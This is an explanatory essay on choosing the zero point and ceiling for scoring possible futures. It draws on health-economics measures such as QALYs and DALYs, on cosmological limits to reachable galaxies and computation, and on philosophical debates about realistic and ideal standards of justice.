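When extinction is worth 99, the distance from zero to one on the scale is a single unit of value, so ordinary differences between futures become enormous differences in score. Small errors in valuing extinction also have large effects. Lowering its value from 99 to 98 changes the mediocre future's score from −39 to −19. At 100, the calculation divides by zero. At 110, the best feasible future still scores 1 but worse futures score higher, so anyone trying to raise the score would make the world worse.

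A negative score is meaningful as long as the best future is better than extinction, but it requires a different gamble, because any gamble between the best future and extinction is better than a future that scores below zero. If a future scores −0.5, extinction is exactly as good as a one-third chance of the best future and a two-thirds chance of that future, since 1/3 − (2/3 × 0.5) = 0.

The average future can also be worse than extinction while the best is far better. Forethought describes a view on which the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. On this view, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the worst future slightly outweighs a near-certainty of the best. MacAskill and Trammell's comparison of survival and quality depends on their assumption that surviving futures have positive value on average. If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures have an average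 value of −0.1, guaranteeing survival would lower the expected value by 0.02, while making every surviving future as good as the best would raise it by 0.88.

### Other places to put zero

Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, argues that calling something good always amounts to comparing it with an alternative. For example, "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that forgetting it would have been worse. If he is right, there is no true zero of value, and replacing extinction with another zero point changes the comparison and therefore the question being answered.

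An empty universe, in which nothing good or bad ever happens, is the natural zero for asking whether history as a whole has been worthwhile. It avoids the problems of animals and aliens, because none exist in it. But it mixes what people can still change with what they can't. Suppose everything up to now has been worth −50, the best feasible future would add 100, and the future we are heading for would add 10. Measured from extinction today, our future scores 10%. Measured from an empty universe, history would be worth −40 with our future and 50 with the best one, so the score is −80%, which suggests a disaster even though the years ahead are good.

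In population ethics, a neutral level of wellbeing serves as a zero point for a single life. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls a level neutral if adding a person at that level makes the world neither better nor worse. He concludes that there is at most one neutral level, although many people think a wide range of levels is neutral. He argues that adding a person can't be exactly as good as not adding her at every level in a range. If it were at both level 5 and level 6, adding her at 5 would be as good as adding her at 6, but level 6 is better for her and no worse for anyone else.

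On critical-level views, the value of an added life is its wellbeing minus this neutral, or critical, level. Bykvist (2007), discussing Broome's theory, points out that this level can differ from the one at which a life is neutral for the person living it. The critical level determines which futures are better than extinction. Suppose the only feasible futures contain ten billion lives at wellbeing 50 or a hundred billion at wellbeing 10. With a critical level of 0, the larger future is best and the smaller one scores 0.5. At a level of 5, the smaller one scores 0.9. At 12, the smaller future is best, and the larger one scores about −0.53 although everyone in it has a life worth living. Broome (2000), in *Cost-benefit analysis and population*, says that the neutral level may be very vague. If it were vague between 0 and 12, the larger future could be anything from the best feasible future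 to one worse than extinction.

The neutral level makes it easy to value a larger population, but a single total hides some troubling trade-offs. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* argues that critical-level views cannot avoid certain "repugnant and sadistic conclusions". With a critical level of 12, for example, adding one person at −50 lowers the total by 62, while adding 32 people at 10 lowers it by 64, so adding the miserable person counts as better.

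Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, defends a neutral range by treating the worlds with and without the added person as incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy", because adding people can then cancel out clear harms and benefits. He also notes that this happens more often the more two populations differ in size. Extinction and a galaxy-spanning civilisation differ enormously in population, so anyone who accepts a wide neutral range may be unable to compare the two ends of Forethought's scale.

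Setting zero at the present world makes it easy to express progress and decline, and people know the present better than any other reference point. But it doesn't show whether the present is good. Forethought suggests that the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. If so, a future that scores zero because nothing has changed might be worse than extinction. "The present" could also mean our current prospects instead of our current conditions. Suppose the future will be either very good, worth 100, or bad, worth 10. If the two are equally likely, our prospects are worth 55, and the good outcome is a gain of 45. If the good outcome is already 95% likely, our prospects are worth 95.5, and the same outcome is a gain of only 4.5.

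Setting zero at the worst feasible future means that no feasible future scores below zero, which suits people who want to express how far we are from disaster. But it hides whether a future is better than extinction, and it compresses the differences between good futures when the worst future is extremely bad. On Forethought's view with a worst future of −10,000, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 measured from extinction. Measured from the worst future, it scores 0.99998 and extinction scores 0.9999.

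## Health measurement, with death as zero and full health as one

Health economists use a scale of this kind for a single person's life. Death is worth zero, full health is worth one, and other health states get scores relative to those two points. Multiplying a state's score by the years a person spends in it gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. For example, ten years in a state that scores 0.85 equal 8.5 QALYs.

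### The standard gamble

The standard gamble is one way to score a health state, and it works like Forethought's gamble between the best future and extinction. A state scores *p* if a person is indifferent between living in it for certain and taking a gamble with a probability *p* of full health and a probability 1 − *p* of immediate death.

Suppose a woman with severe back pain could have an operation that would either cure her or kill her. She would refuse it at an 80% chance of a cure, accept at 90%, and have no preference at 85%, so life with her back pain scores 0.85. If she has ten years to live, a safe cure would add 1.5 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the same as giving another patient an extra year and a half in full health.

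Interviewers sometimes use a different bottom for most of the gambles. *Analysis of SF-6D Health State Utility Scores* describes interviews about the SF-6D, a standard system for describing health states. Respondents compared most states with a gamble between the best state and "the pits", the worst one. They then valued the pits itself against death, and the researchers moved every score onto the death scale:

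**score = SG + (1 − SG) × P**

SG is the state's score measured from the pits, and P is the value of the pits measured from death. If SG is 0.8 and the pits is worth 0.25, the state scores 0.85. If the pits is worth −0.5, the same state scores 0.7, even though the respondent's answer about the state is unchanged.

### States worse than death

A negative value for the pits means that the respondent would rather die at once than live in that state. Negative values are not rare. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, 31 of 200 participants rated an acute stroke as worse than being dead.

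Like futures worse than extinction, these states need a different gamble. The interviewers in *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D* made death the certain option, and the gamble offered a chance *p* of full health and the bad state otherwise. When the two options are equally attractive, the gamble is worth zero, so the value *v* of the bad state follows:

**p + (1 − p) × v = 0, so v = −p / (1 − p)**

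A person who needs a 50% chance of full health to accept the gamble gives the state a value of −1. Someone who needs 90% gives it −9, and someone who needs 99% gives it −99. Values can't exceed 1 because full health is the top of the scale, but they have no lower limit.

The time trade-off, another common method, has the same problem. Respondents say how many years of life they would give up, rather than what risk of death they would accept. For a state worse than death, *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* describes a choice between dying immediately and living ten more years, some in the state and the rest in full health. The shortest time in the state that respondents could choose was three months. Someone who finds three months in the state and then 9.75 healthy years no better than immediate death gives the state a score of −9.75 / 0.25, or −39.

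A few such answers can greatly lower an average. If nine people score a state at 0.8 and a tenth person scores it at −39, the mean is −3.18, so the group appears to consider the state far worse than death. Researchers usually prevent this before they publish a value set, which lists a score for every state that a questionnaire can describe. The Canadian researchers replaced each negative score *v* with *v* / (1 − *v*), which turns −39 into −0.975 and raises the mean to 0.62. The SF-6D researchers assigned −*p* to states worse than death, which gives the same result. *Population preference values for health states* instead replaced every score below −1 with −1.

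Rescaling changes what the numbers mean. A raw score of −1 means that one year in the state cancels out one year of full health. The Canadian formula turns it into −0.5, which means that it takes two years in the state to cancel out one healthy year, a trade the respondent never agreed to. Because the formula compresses only the values below death, the result is no longer an interval scale of people's answers. *The QALY is ableist* calls the usual limit of −1 rather arbitrary but acknowledges that very low values can distort averages.

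There is some reason to limit negative scores, because the most extreme raw scores depend on the questionnaire. With steps of one month instead of three, the lowest possible Canadian score would have been −119 rather than −39. This is a reason to distrust −39, but it doesn't show that −0.975 is right.

*The QALY is ableist* also objects to the ethical implications of scoring states as worse than death. On such a scale, saving the life of someone in a state with a negative score counts as a loss, even if that person wants to live and the score came from a survey of other people.

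### Three reference lives

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures shortfall directly because it counts down from a long life in full health, whereas QALYs count up from death. One DALY is the loss of the equivalent of one healthy year. A population's total is the sum of the years people lose by dying early and the years they live in poor health, with each year of poor health multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) studies, a series of worldwide estimates that began in the 1990s, introduced the measure. Early death made up 1.81 billion of the 2.80 billion DALYs lost in 2023, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*.

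Counting the years lost to a death requires an assumption about how long the person could have lived. The GBD studies take this from a reference life table, which lists the expected remaining years of life at each age. *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2015* (Mathers, 2017) explains how the table changed.

The first study, for 1990, used a model life table with a life expectancy at birth of 82.5 years for women and 80.0 for men. The women's figure was close to the life expectancy of Japanese women, then the highest in the world. The men's figure was lower because the researchers assumed a minimum biological difference between the sexes, which they estimated from the gap between men and women in the best-off communities of rich countries.

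The 2010 study dropped the distinction between men and women. Its table used the lowest death rate observed for each age group in any country of more than five million people, which gave a life expectancy of 86.0 years. The lowest rate for infants could come from one country and the lowest rate for seventy-year-olds from another, so no single population had to match the whole table.

Experts who advised the World Health Organization (WHO) objected that some deaths are preventable even where death rates are lowest. Mathers adds that Japanese women had already passed the new standard, with a life expectancy of 87.1 years in 2013. WHO therefore used the highest national life expectancy the United Nations projected for 2050, 91.9 years for women in Japan and South Korea. Mathers concedes that people may eventually live longer still, but says many people alive today will probably reach these ages.

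The table below gives the years of life lost to individual deaths and to all deaths in 2011, without the age weights and discounting that the early studies used.

| | GBD 1990: model table | GBD 2010: lowest observed death rates | WHO: projected for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn girl | 82.43 | 86.01 | 91.93 |
| Woman aged 60–64 | 22.64 | 25.55 | 30.25 |
| Man aged 60–64 | 19.65 | 25.55 | 30.25 |
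| Woman aged 85 or over | 3.59 | 5.05 | 7.60 |
| All deaths in 2011 (millions of years) | 1,567 | 1,775 | 2,016 |
| Share from infectious, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions | 45% | 43% | 41% |
| Share from noncommunicable diseases | 42% | 44% | 46% |

A woman who dies at 62 loses 22.64 years by the first table and 30.25 by the third, an increase of a third. She lived 73% of her possible life by the first table and 67% by the third. For a man who dies at the same age, the loss rises by 54%, partly because the later tables no longer assume that men must die sooner than women.

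A new unit on Forethought's scale would change every future's score in the same proportion, but a new life table changes some losses more than others. Going from the first table to the third adds 12% to the loss when a newborn girl dies but more than doubles it when a woman over 85 dies. One newborn girl's death counts as much as 23 deaths of women over 85 in the first table and as much as 12 in the third. The choice of table also affects which diseases look worst. For the same deaths in 2011, infectious, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions took more years of life than noncommunicable diseases under the 1990 table, but fewer under both later tables.

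Even a population that matched the reference table exactly would lose years of life. Martinez, Soliz and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, note that a death at any age, even above 100, counts as some loss, because someone that old can still expect to live a little longer. No population could therefore reduce the total to zero while people still die, so Mathers's description of it as the gap between a population and the reference population is incomplete.

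A standard built from the lowest observed death rates also rises as those rates fall. By the 2019 study, the standard life expectancy had risen from 86.0 to 88.9 years. A country with unchanged death rates would seem to lose more years under the new table, which is the "receding oasis" problem that MacAskill and Moorhouse warned about. Comparisons over time therefore need the same table for every year. WHO warns that the estimates in *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) are not comparable with its earlier releases because some data and methods have changed.

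The age weights and discounting had an even larger effect than the choice of table. The early studies gave less weight to years lived in childhood and old age, and they discounted future years by 3% a year. Together these rules cut the 2011 total from 1,567 million years to 765 million. Defenders argued that discounting the future costs of health care but not its benefits leads to paradoxes in decision-making. Critics replied that a healthy year in the future is just as important as one now. The GBD researchers consulted 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists in 2011 and dropped both rules.

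### The life a person would have had

COVID-19 revived the argument about reference tables, because most of the people it killed were old and many were already ill. Ferenci (2022), in *The Author Replies*, compared several methods on deaths in Hungary among people over 50. The average loss per death was 10.7 years by Hungary's own life table and 17.9 by the GBD 2019 table. Adjusting the national figure for the illnesses people already had lowered it to 9.4. With a fixed target age of 70, the average was only 2.4 years, because a death after 70 counts as no loss. Shedrawy, Ernst and colleagues (2023), in *The burden of disease due to COVID-19 in Sweden 2020–2021*, found that switching from Sweden's life table to the GBD table raised the loss from 151,778 years to 244,511.

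Devleesschauwer, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing the years of life lost due to COVID-19*, defend the ideal table. If a pandemic lowers a country's life expectancy, a national table assigns fewer lost years to each death, which leaves part of the damage uncounted. National tables also make a death count for less in a country where people die younger. A 75-year-old woman in Singapore can expect to live 3.67 years longer than one in Scotland. The gap between the most and least deprived areas within Scotland is 2.91 years, yet few people would want to count deaths in poor neighbourhoods as smaller losses.

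*Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* uses national tables because they come closer to what a policy could achieve, but it accepts a common reference table for comparisons between countries. A health minister estimating how many years a vaccine would have saved in Hungary should not use 17.9 years per death, because most of the people it saved would later have died at ordinary Hungarian ages.

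Devleesschauwer and colleagues reply that nobody can overestimate years of life lost, because nobody can observe the life that didn't happen and so there is no true value. This goes too far, because an estimate of how long a particular person would have lived without COVID-19 can be wrong even if we can't observe the answer. The ideal table instead measures how far that person's life fell short of one without avoidable risks. Both measures are reasonable, and the Hungarian figures show that they can differ by two thirds.

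### One life's distance from death

The gamble also doesn't show how one person's scale compares with another's. The woman with back pain compared only outcomes for herself, so her score of 0.85 places back pain between her death and her full health but doesn't measure how much she would lose by dying. Adding her QALYs to someone else's requires assuming that a year of full health has the same value for both of them.

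Comparing people's health gains in QALYs assumes that a healthy year is worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that it is worth twice as much to Ana as to Ben, because she has more to live for. Ana's illness scores 0.85 and Ben's scores 0.8, so curing Ana for a year gains 0.15 QALYs and curing Ben gains 0.2. But measured in units of Ben's healthy year, curing Ana gains 0.3 and curing Ben gains 0.2. Comparing moral theories by setting each theory's worst option at zero and its best at one requires a similar assumption.

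One defence is that the equal distance is a rule of fairness. A health service that gave priority to people with more to enjoy would favour those who are already fortunate. Martinez and colleagues similarly praise years of life lost because a death at a given age counts the same wherever it happens. Fairness is a good moral reason to treat people's healthy years as equal, but it doesn't show that those years are equally valuable to the people who live them.

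The early GBD researchers used a method called the person trade-off, in which small groups of health professionals weighed benefits to different numbers of people in different states of health. Several commentators called the GBD version unethical, and participants in a later European study refused to use it. Adding up QALYs avoids asking anyone to make these trade-offs between people, but the total still implies a way of making them.

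The GBD researchers later clarified that DALYs measure loss of health, not loss of wellbeing or the social value of health. This makes it easier to defend treating the distance between death and full health as equal for everyone, since two people in full health are equally healthy however much they enjoy life. But a larger total of health is then not automatically a better outcome, so using that total to set priorities requires a separate argument about what health is worth.

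The narrower definition also changed the scores. For the 2010 study, more than 30,000 survey respondents compared descriptions of people in different health states and chose who was healthier. The disability weight fell from 0.60 to 0.195 for blindness and from 0.82 to 0.126 for severe intellectual disability. The researcher Erik Nord objected that people don't ordinarily think of a blind person as ill, so the question missed much of what people lose when they are blind. The GBD researchers accepted that some weights were implausible and ran new surveys with revised descriptions. These raised the weight for complete deafness from 0.033 to 0.215 but left the weight for blindness almost unchanged at 0.187. WHO set its own weight for blindness at 0.338. Ten years of blindness therefore count as a loss of 6 healthy years under the original weight, about 1.9 under the newer GBD weight and about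 3.4 under WHO's.

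## Physical limits as the ceiling

Health researchers based their ceiling on death rates that some country had reached or would probably reach by 2050. The physical ceiling for the whole future is much higher, because it doesn't depend on what anyone has achieved or expects to achieve.

### From stars to lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and put it at roughly 10¹³ stars. The supercluster contains a small part of the resources humanity might reach, but it was big enough to make his point. He thought aliens were more likely to have arrived first if the region were larger.

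In Bostrom's low estimate, about ten billion people live around an average star, so the supercluster supports 10²³ people at a time. In his high estimate, the people are computer simulations. A planet-sized computer running on a star's energy might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, every second of delay in colonization prevents over 10¹³ biological lives or about 3 × 10²⁸ digital ones, which he rounds to 10²⁹.

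Bostrom wanted conservative figures, so he set aside a much higher estimate from the astronomer Milan Ćirković, at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century. Ćirković based this on the rate at which the supercluster's entropy (roughly, its disorder) increases. His estimate assumes that a civilisation could use all of the lost order, which no known technology comes close to doing. Bostrom's high estimate requires no machines beyond those engineers have already outlined on paper, but it does assume that a simulation can be a person. Both of Bostrom's estimates assume that the lives would be worth living, and that a life doesn't count for less because it comes later or because many other people exist.

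These estimates are rates of loss, but a ceiling is a total, so we also need to know how long the stars stay useful. Over a billion years, the low estimate comes to 10³⁰ lives and the high one to 10⁴⁵. Bostrom used these long durations to argue for safety over speed. For someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk that humanity never settles space is worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the reference entry *astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the phrase for the value lost if expansion fails or goes badly, rather than for the value lost through delay.

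### How much is within reach

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated the largest region that anything we do could ever affect. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light sent today towards a distant enough galaxy will never reach it. The limit is currently 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the region inside it the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

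The limit moves inwards by about one light year each year, putting about three more galaxies out of reach. This is thousands of stars a second, but only one part in five billion of the total. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by even that much. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach.

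Light can travel to the edge of this region, but spacecraft can't get quite as far. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how much of it spacecraft could reach. They consider machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build, an approach called exploratory engineering. In their plan, automated factories take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. The swarm powers launchers that fire probes at every galaxy in range. Each probe carries a 30-gram device that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself. Even the most energy-intensive version of the plan uses only six hours of the swarm's power.

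A probe's range depends heavily on its speed. The expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so one launched at half the speed of light gets only about a quarter of the way to Ord's limit. A probe that kept boosting back to half the speed of light would get halfway. Because volume increases with the cube of distance, the coasting probe could reach about 1.5% of the affectable universe and the other 12.5%.

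Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy a probe, so it would take about 31 launches for one probe to survive the longest journey. If such grains were ten times as common, it would take nearly 10¹⁵ launches for each of the farthest galaxies, according to their formula.

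### One galaxy out of 20 billion

On a linear view, the most value a civilisation can create is proportional to the resources it uses. Forethought applies this to an ideal society that fills the Milky Way but goes no further. If nobody else would have put the other galaxies to extremely good use, this society would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, a shortfall of 99.999999995%.

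The table shows how that society's score depends on which galaxies count as reachable. Each galaxy has equal weight, and the middle rows use Armstrong and Sandberg's counts, which cover only bright galaxies.

| What counts as reachable | Galaxies | Score of an ideal Milky Way society |
|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 1 | 1 |
| The Local Group | 55 | 1.8% |
| Galaxies in range of probes launched at 50% of light speed | 116 million | 1 in 116 million |
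| Galaxies in range of probes launched at 99% of light speed | 4.1 billion | 1 in 4.1 billion |
| The affectable universe | 20 billion | 1 in 20 billion |

Even the last row has a wide range if we count stars instead of galaxies. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so its share of the stars in the affectable universe is between one in 4 billion and one in 400 billion.

A linear view also assumes that each galaxy's value can be counted separately and added up. This is wrong if much of the value comes from contact, such as through knowledge that a whole civilisation shares. A ship could reach and return from only about 2 billion galaxies, and even those will eventually lose contact with one another. If a project had to stay in one place permanently, Ord suggests that a civilisation could use at least a large natural cluster. The Virgo cluster has around 1,000 galaxies. If that were the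 ceiling, an ideal society limited to the Milky Way would achieve about a thousandth of the possible value.

### What the best use is worth

The physical ceiling on a linear view is the product of two quantities:

**ceiling = resources within reach × value of the best use of each unit**

A future's score is the share of resources it uses, multiplied by how good its uses are compared with the best use. A civilisation that uses half of the resources in ways 1% as good as the best scores 0.5%. If someone then discovered a use a thousand times better than the supposed best, the score would fall to 0.0005%. The one-in-20-billion figure doesn't depend on how good the best use is, but only because Forethought stipulates that the Milky Way society is ideal, so the value of the best use cancels out when that society is compared with the best future.

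The amount of usable matter is uncertain too. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up about 98% of all matter, and Ord says we may never be able to use either. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. But if galaxies contain similar mixtures of matter, a better way of extracting energy raises the Milky Way's output and the ceiling in the same proportion.

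We know far less about the value of the best use. Bostrom's two estimates of the number of lives cover the same stars but differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, because one assumes biological people and the other digital minds. By comparison, the whole affectable universe contains only about 170 times as many galaxies as probes launched at half the speed of light could reach. The number of lives also isn't a measure of value. If digital minds feel nothing, a person who thinks only experience matters would place no value on the larger population.

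Forethought argues that the distribution of value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than almost all the others. The best arrangement of matter might be a planet that lasts for an epoch or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. In one survey that Forethought cites, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about the far future, since all the respondents had human brains and intensity is not the same as value. But it suggests that the range of human experience is a poor guide to the maximum, which a linear score depends on.

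### Waiting for a colder universe

Even if value is proportional to computation, physicists disagree about how much computation, and therefore how much value, a given amount of matter can produce.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argued that a civilisation could compute vastly more by waiting. Their argument rests on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information:

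**E = kT ln 2**

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its steps reversibly, but it must still erase some bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvins. In about 1.4 trillion years, the expansion of the universe will have cooled it to its minimum of around 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, and the same energy could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. Earth's mass alone could then power about a hundred times as much computation as the whole observable universe could today.

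If that is right, a civilisation that fills every reachable galaxy and computes immediately scores about 10⁻³⁰. Sandberg and colleagues accept that the practical gain would be smaller. At the minimum temperature, a supercluster-sized computer would need 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat from one erasure. They estimate that the matter in a supercluster could power 10¹¹⁵ erasures at that temperature but only 10⁹³ at a more realistic one, so their ceiling varies by a factor of 10²².

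Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that a civilisation doesn't have to send its waste heat into the sky. Heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can drive an engine, the engine can power the erasures, and the cold object can absorb the entropy. This works until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends on how far the objects started from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space. Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned that ordered matter could be used for erasures, but presumed that making it would take work unless it occurred naturally. Bennett and colleagues point out that enormous amounts do occur naturally.

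Their reply removes the reason to wait now, because a civilisation can use up these differences first without losing any later benefit from the cold. Waiting does help once the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature. If that matter ends up at 300 kelvins, Bennett and colleagues' formula implies that it could support about a thousand times as many erasures with space at 0.003 kelvins as with space at 3 kelvins. They doubt that this gain would survive a more realistic model, because heat would escape ever more slowly and no insulation is perfect. Their reply doesn't establish how much computation is possible in the end.

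New evidence about dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, could also move the ceiling. Ord assumes that its density stays constant, which fitted the measurements available in 2021 to within about 10%. If dark energy thinned out quickly enough, the expansion would stop accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies would have no limit. If it grew denser, it would eventually tear galaxies, planets and atoms apart. Either discovery would change the score of every future, which is one objection to using the best possible outcome as a common unit for rival moral theories.

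### Possible for whom?

An outcome can be physically possible even though nobody could or would bring it about. Reaching half of the affectable galaxies takes 30 billion years at the speed of light, more than twice the present age of the universe. A civilisation would have to keep its aims that long, and Ord warns that its values might drift until something very different had replaced it. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that some group would probably want to expand, but several of the motives they describe have nothing to do with using the galaxies well. A government might send "police probes" everywhere just to stop dissidents from escaping. It would then control nearly all the reachable resources but could still achieve almost none of the possible value.

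Unlike a purely physical ceiling, Forethought's percentile takes these doubts into account. If the chance of a future anywhere near the physical maximum is below one in ten thousand, the best feasible future is worth less than that maximum, and an ideal Milky Way society scores more than one 20-billionth.

A defender of the physical ceiling can reply that an upper bound is useful even if nobody expects to reach it. Engineers compare heat engines with a theoretical maximum efficiency that they don't expect to achieve. Ord's count of galaxies provides a similar bound. If nobody can settle more than 20 billion galaxies, then on a linear view an ideal Milky Way society achieves at least one 20-billionth of the best possible value, and a larger share if the real limit is lower.

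Common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people at a time, while Bostrom's conservative estimate for the Virgo Supercluster is 10²³. If those people would be equally happy and value is proportional to their number, common-sense utopia achieves at most a trillionth of the value that is physically possible. Someone who thinks humanity will never leave the solar system can accept that figure and still believe that people could not have achieved anything better than common-sense utopia.

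## Realistic institutions or moral ideals as the ceiling

The best achievable future could be defined as the best society people could realistically build and sustain, or as the one they could have if they behaved as they should. Someone who thinks common-sense utopia is the most people could achieve is using the first definition. The second might set the ceiling much higher. Political philosophers have had the same disagreement about justice, because they must decide how much human selfishness and weakness to allow for in the standard they use to judge societies.

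### Rawls's realistic utopia

The philosopher John Rawls wanted a standard that was both ambitious and achievable, which he called a "realistic utopia" in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). *Probing the Limits of Rawls's Realistic Utopia* (Förster, 2016) describes the project as probing the limits of practicable political possibility. Rawls followed Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who proposed to take people as they are and laws as they might be.

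Taking people as they are means holding general facts about human life fixed. For example, Rawls assumes that people respond to material incentives, and he rejects any principle of justice that human psychology would make unstable. *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (David Wiens, 2014) gives the example of a society that makes everyone's income equal. The society produces about as much as before if people work just as hard without the prospect of higher pay. Otherwise it produces less, and total welfare is lower than it could have been. A philosopher who holds people's response to incentives fixed will therefore expect lower output and welfare from such a society than a philosopher who doesn't.

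In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls idealises society by assuming that almost everyone accepts the principles of justice and complies with them. He also assumes that economic, technological and cultural conditions are good enough for just institutions to work. For simplicity, he treats the society as closed off from all others.

Rawls can assume near-perfect compliance and still insist on realism about human nature, because the realism limits only what his theory demands. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, distinguishes a theory's starting assumptions from the demands it ends up making. Rawls's assumption of compliance is unrealistic, but he accepts only principles that people with ordinary human motives could come to comply with.

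Rawls held that existing institutions are unjust to the extent that they depart, without sufficient reason, from the ideal of a perfectly just society. He thought we need this ideal to understand real injustices systematically, because without it we would have no common standard for judging them. The economist Amartya Sen argues that we can compare societies without an ideal, but measuring how far a society falls short of the best does require one.

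Measuring a shortfall from justice also requires that injustice come in degrees. In *Replies to critics*, the philosopher David Estlund (2020) separates the questions of whether a society is just, which of two societies is more just, and how close a society is to being just. He thinks justice could turn out to have no degrees, in which case no unjust society would be closer to the ceiling than any other.

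### What people won't do and what they can't do

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) that facts about human limits should not shape our conception of justice at all. On his view, if justice means that each person gets her due, it remains her due even when nobody can give it to her, so the ceiling for justice can be higher than anyone could reach. Facts about incentives still matter when a society chooses its rules, because it then has to weigh justice against stability and efficiency. For example, high pay that keeps surgeons at work might be good policy and still be unjust.

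In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) grants for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. He argues only for the more modest claim that a theory of justice is not defective merely because no society will ever meet its standard. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) defends this claim with a series of examples.

Estlund could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he never will. Even if the chance of his doing it fell to zero, the dance would be no harder. So even if a society will never be just, it doesn't follow that it can't be.

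The critic might reply that human nature makes people unable even to want to be just. Estlund answers with the example of Messy Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, and he would succeed if he tried and didn't give up. He would be silly to claim that his selfishness frees him from the duty. Estlund's *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* makes the same distinction between being unable to muster the will to do something and being unable to do it.

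Suppose Nina stands in line behind Bill with the same excuse, then Kim, and then everyone else alive. Each gets the same answer as Bill, since an excuse doesn't get better when more people make it. Estlund concludes that even if selfishness is part of human nature, that doesn't refute a theory on which people ought to be less selfish.

This allows a moral ceiling far above anything we should expect, and Estlund admits that trying to reach it could do harm. A society of impartial people might be better off without a system for compensating victims of injustice, which can encourage people to think selfishly, but abolishing compensation among ordinary people could be a disaster. So a society might have a duty to build certain institutions and comply with them, but be right not to build them if it won't comply. Similarly, a professor who will never finish a review may be right to decline it.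 Estlund holds that realism constrains practical proposals but not principles of justice.

In *Against Utopianism*, the philosopher David Enoch (2018) accepts Estlund's point about a single agent but replies that politics always involves several. You may not have to jump in to save a drowning swimmer if a lifeguard is about to do it, but you do if you know that she won't. Her failure doesn't excuse her, but it changes your duty. In the same way, selfishness doesn't excuse citizens, but it can change what the state ought to do. Enoch thinks this explains the common complaint that Marxism ignores human nature, which he takes to be about how institutions should act when citizens put themselves first.

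Enoch's reply is the most serious, because people who ask what justice requires often want to know what a government should do. Estlund answers it in a passage of his book, which Southwood quotes in *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction*. A state might not introduce equal civil rights because a virulently racist public would successfully resist them. The state may be acting as it should, given what the public will do, but the society is still unjust. Enoch and Estlund can both be right, because the public's racism limits what the state should attempt and is also a large part of the society's shortfall from justice.

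Southwood also questions whether Estlund can consistently grant that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. He imagines a second Bill who programs a powerful robot to stop him if he tries to dispose of his rubbish properly. This Bill really can't do it, but excusing him seems as lenient as excusing Messy Bill. Estlund denies that the second Bill still has a duty to do what he has made impossible. That seems defensible, since the neighbours can blame him for programming the robot.

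### Feasible if people try

These arguments depend on what is feasible for people to do, and philosophers disagree about how to define feasibility. Some call an outcome infeasible if achieving it would require excessive sacrifices. Southwood objects that whether an outcome requires too much sacrifice is a separate question from whether it is possible. An outcome can also be feasible but very unlikely. For example, Australia could invade Tuvalu but almost certainly won't.

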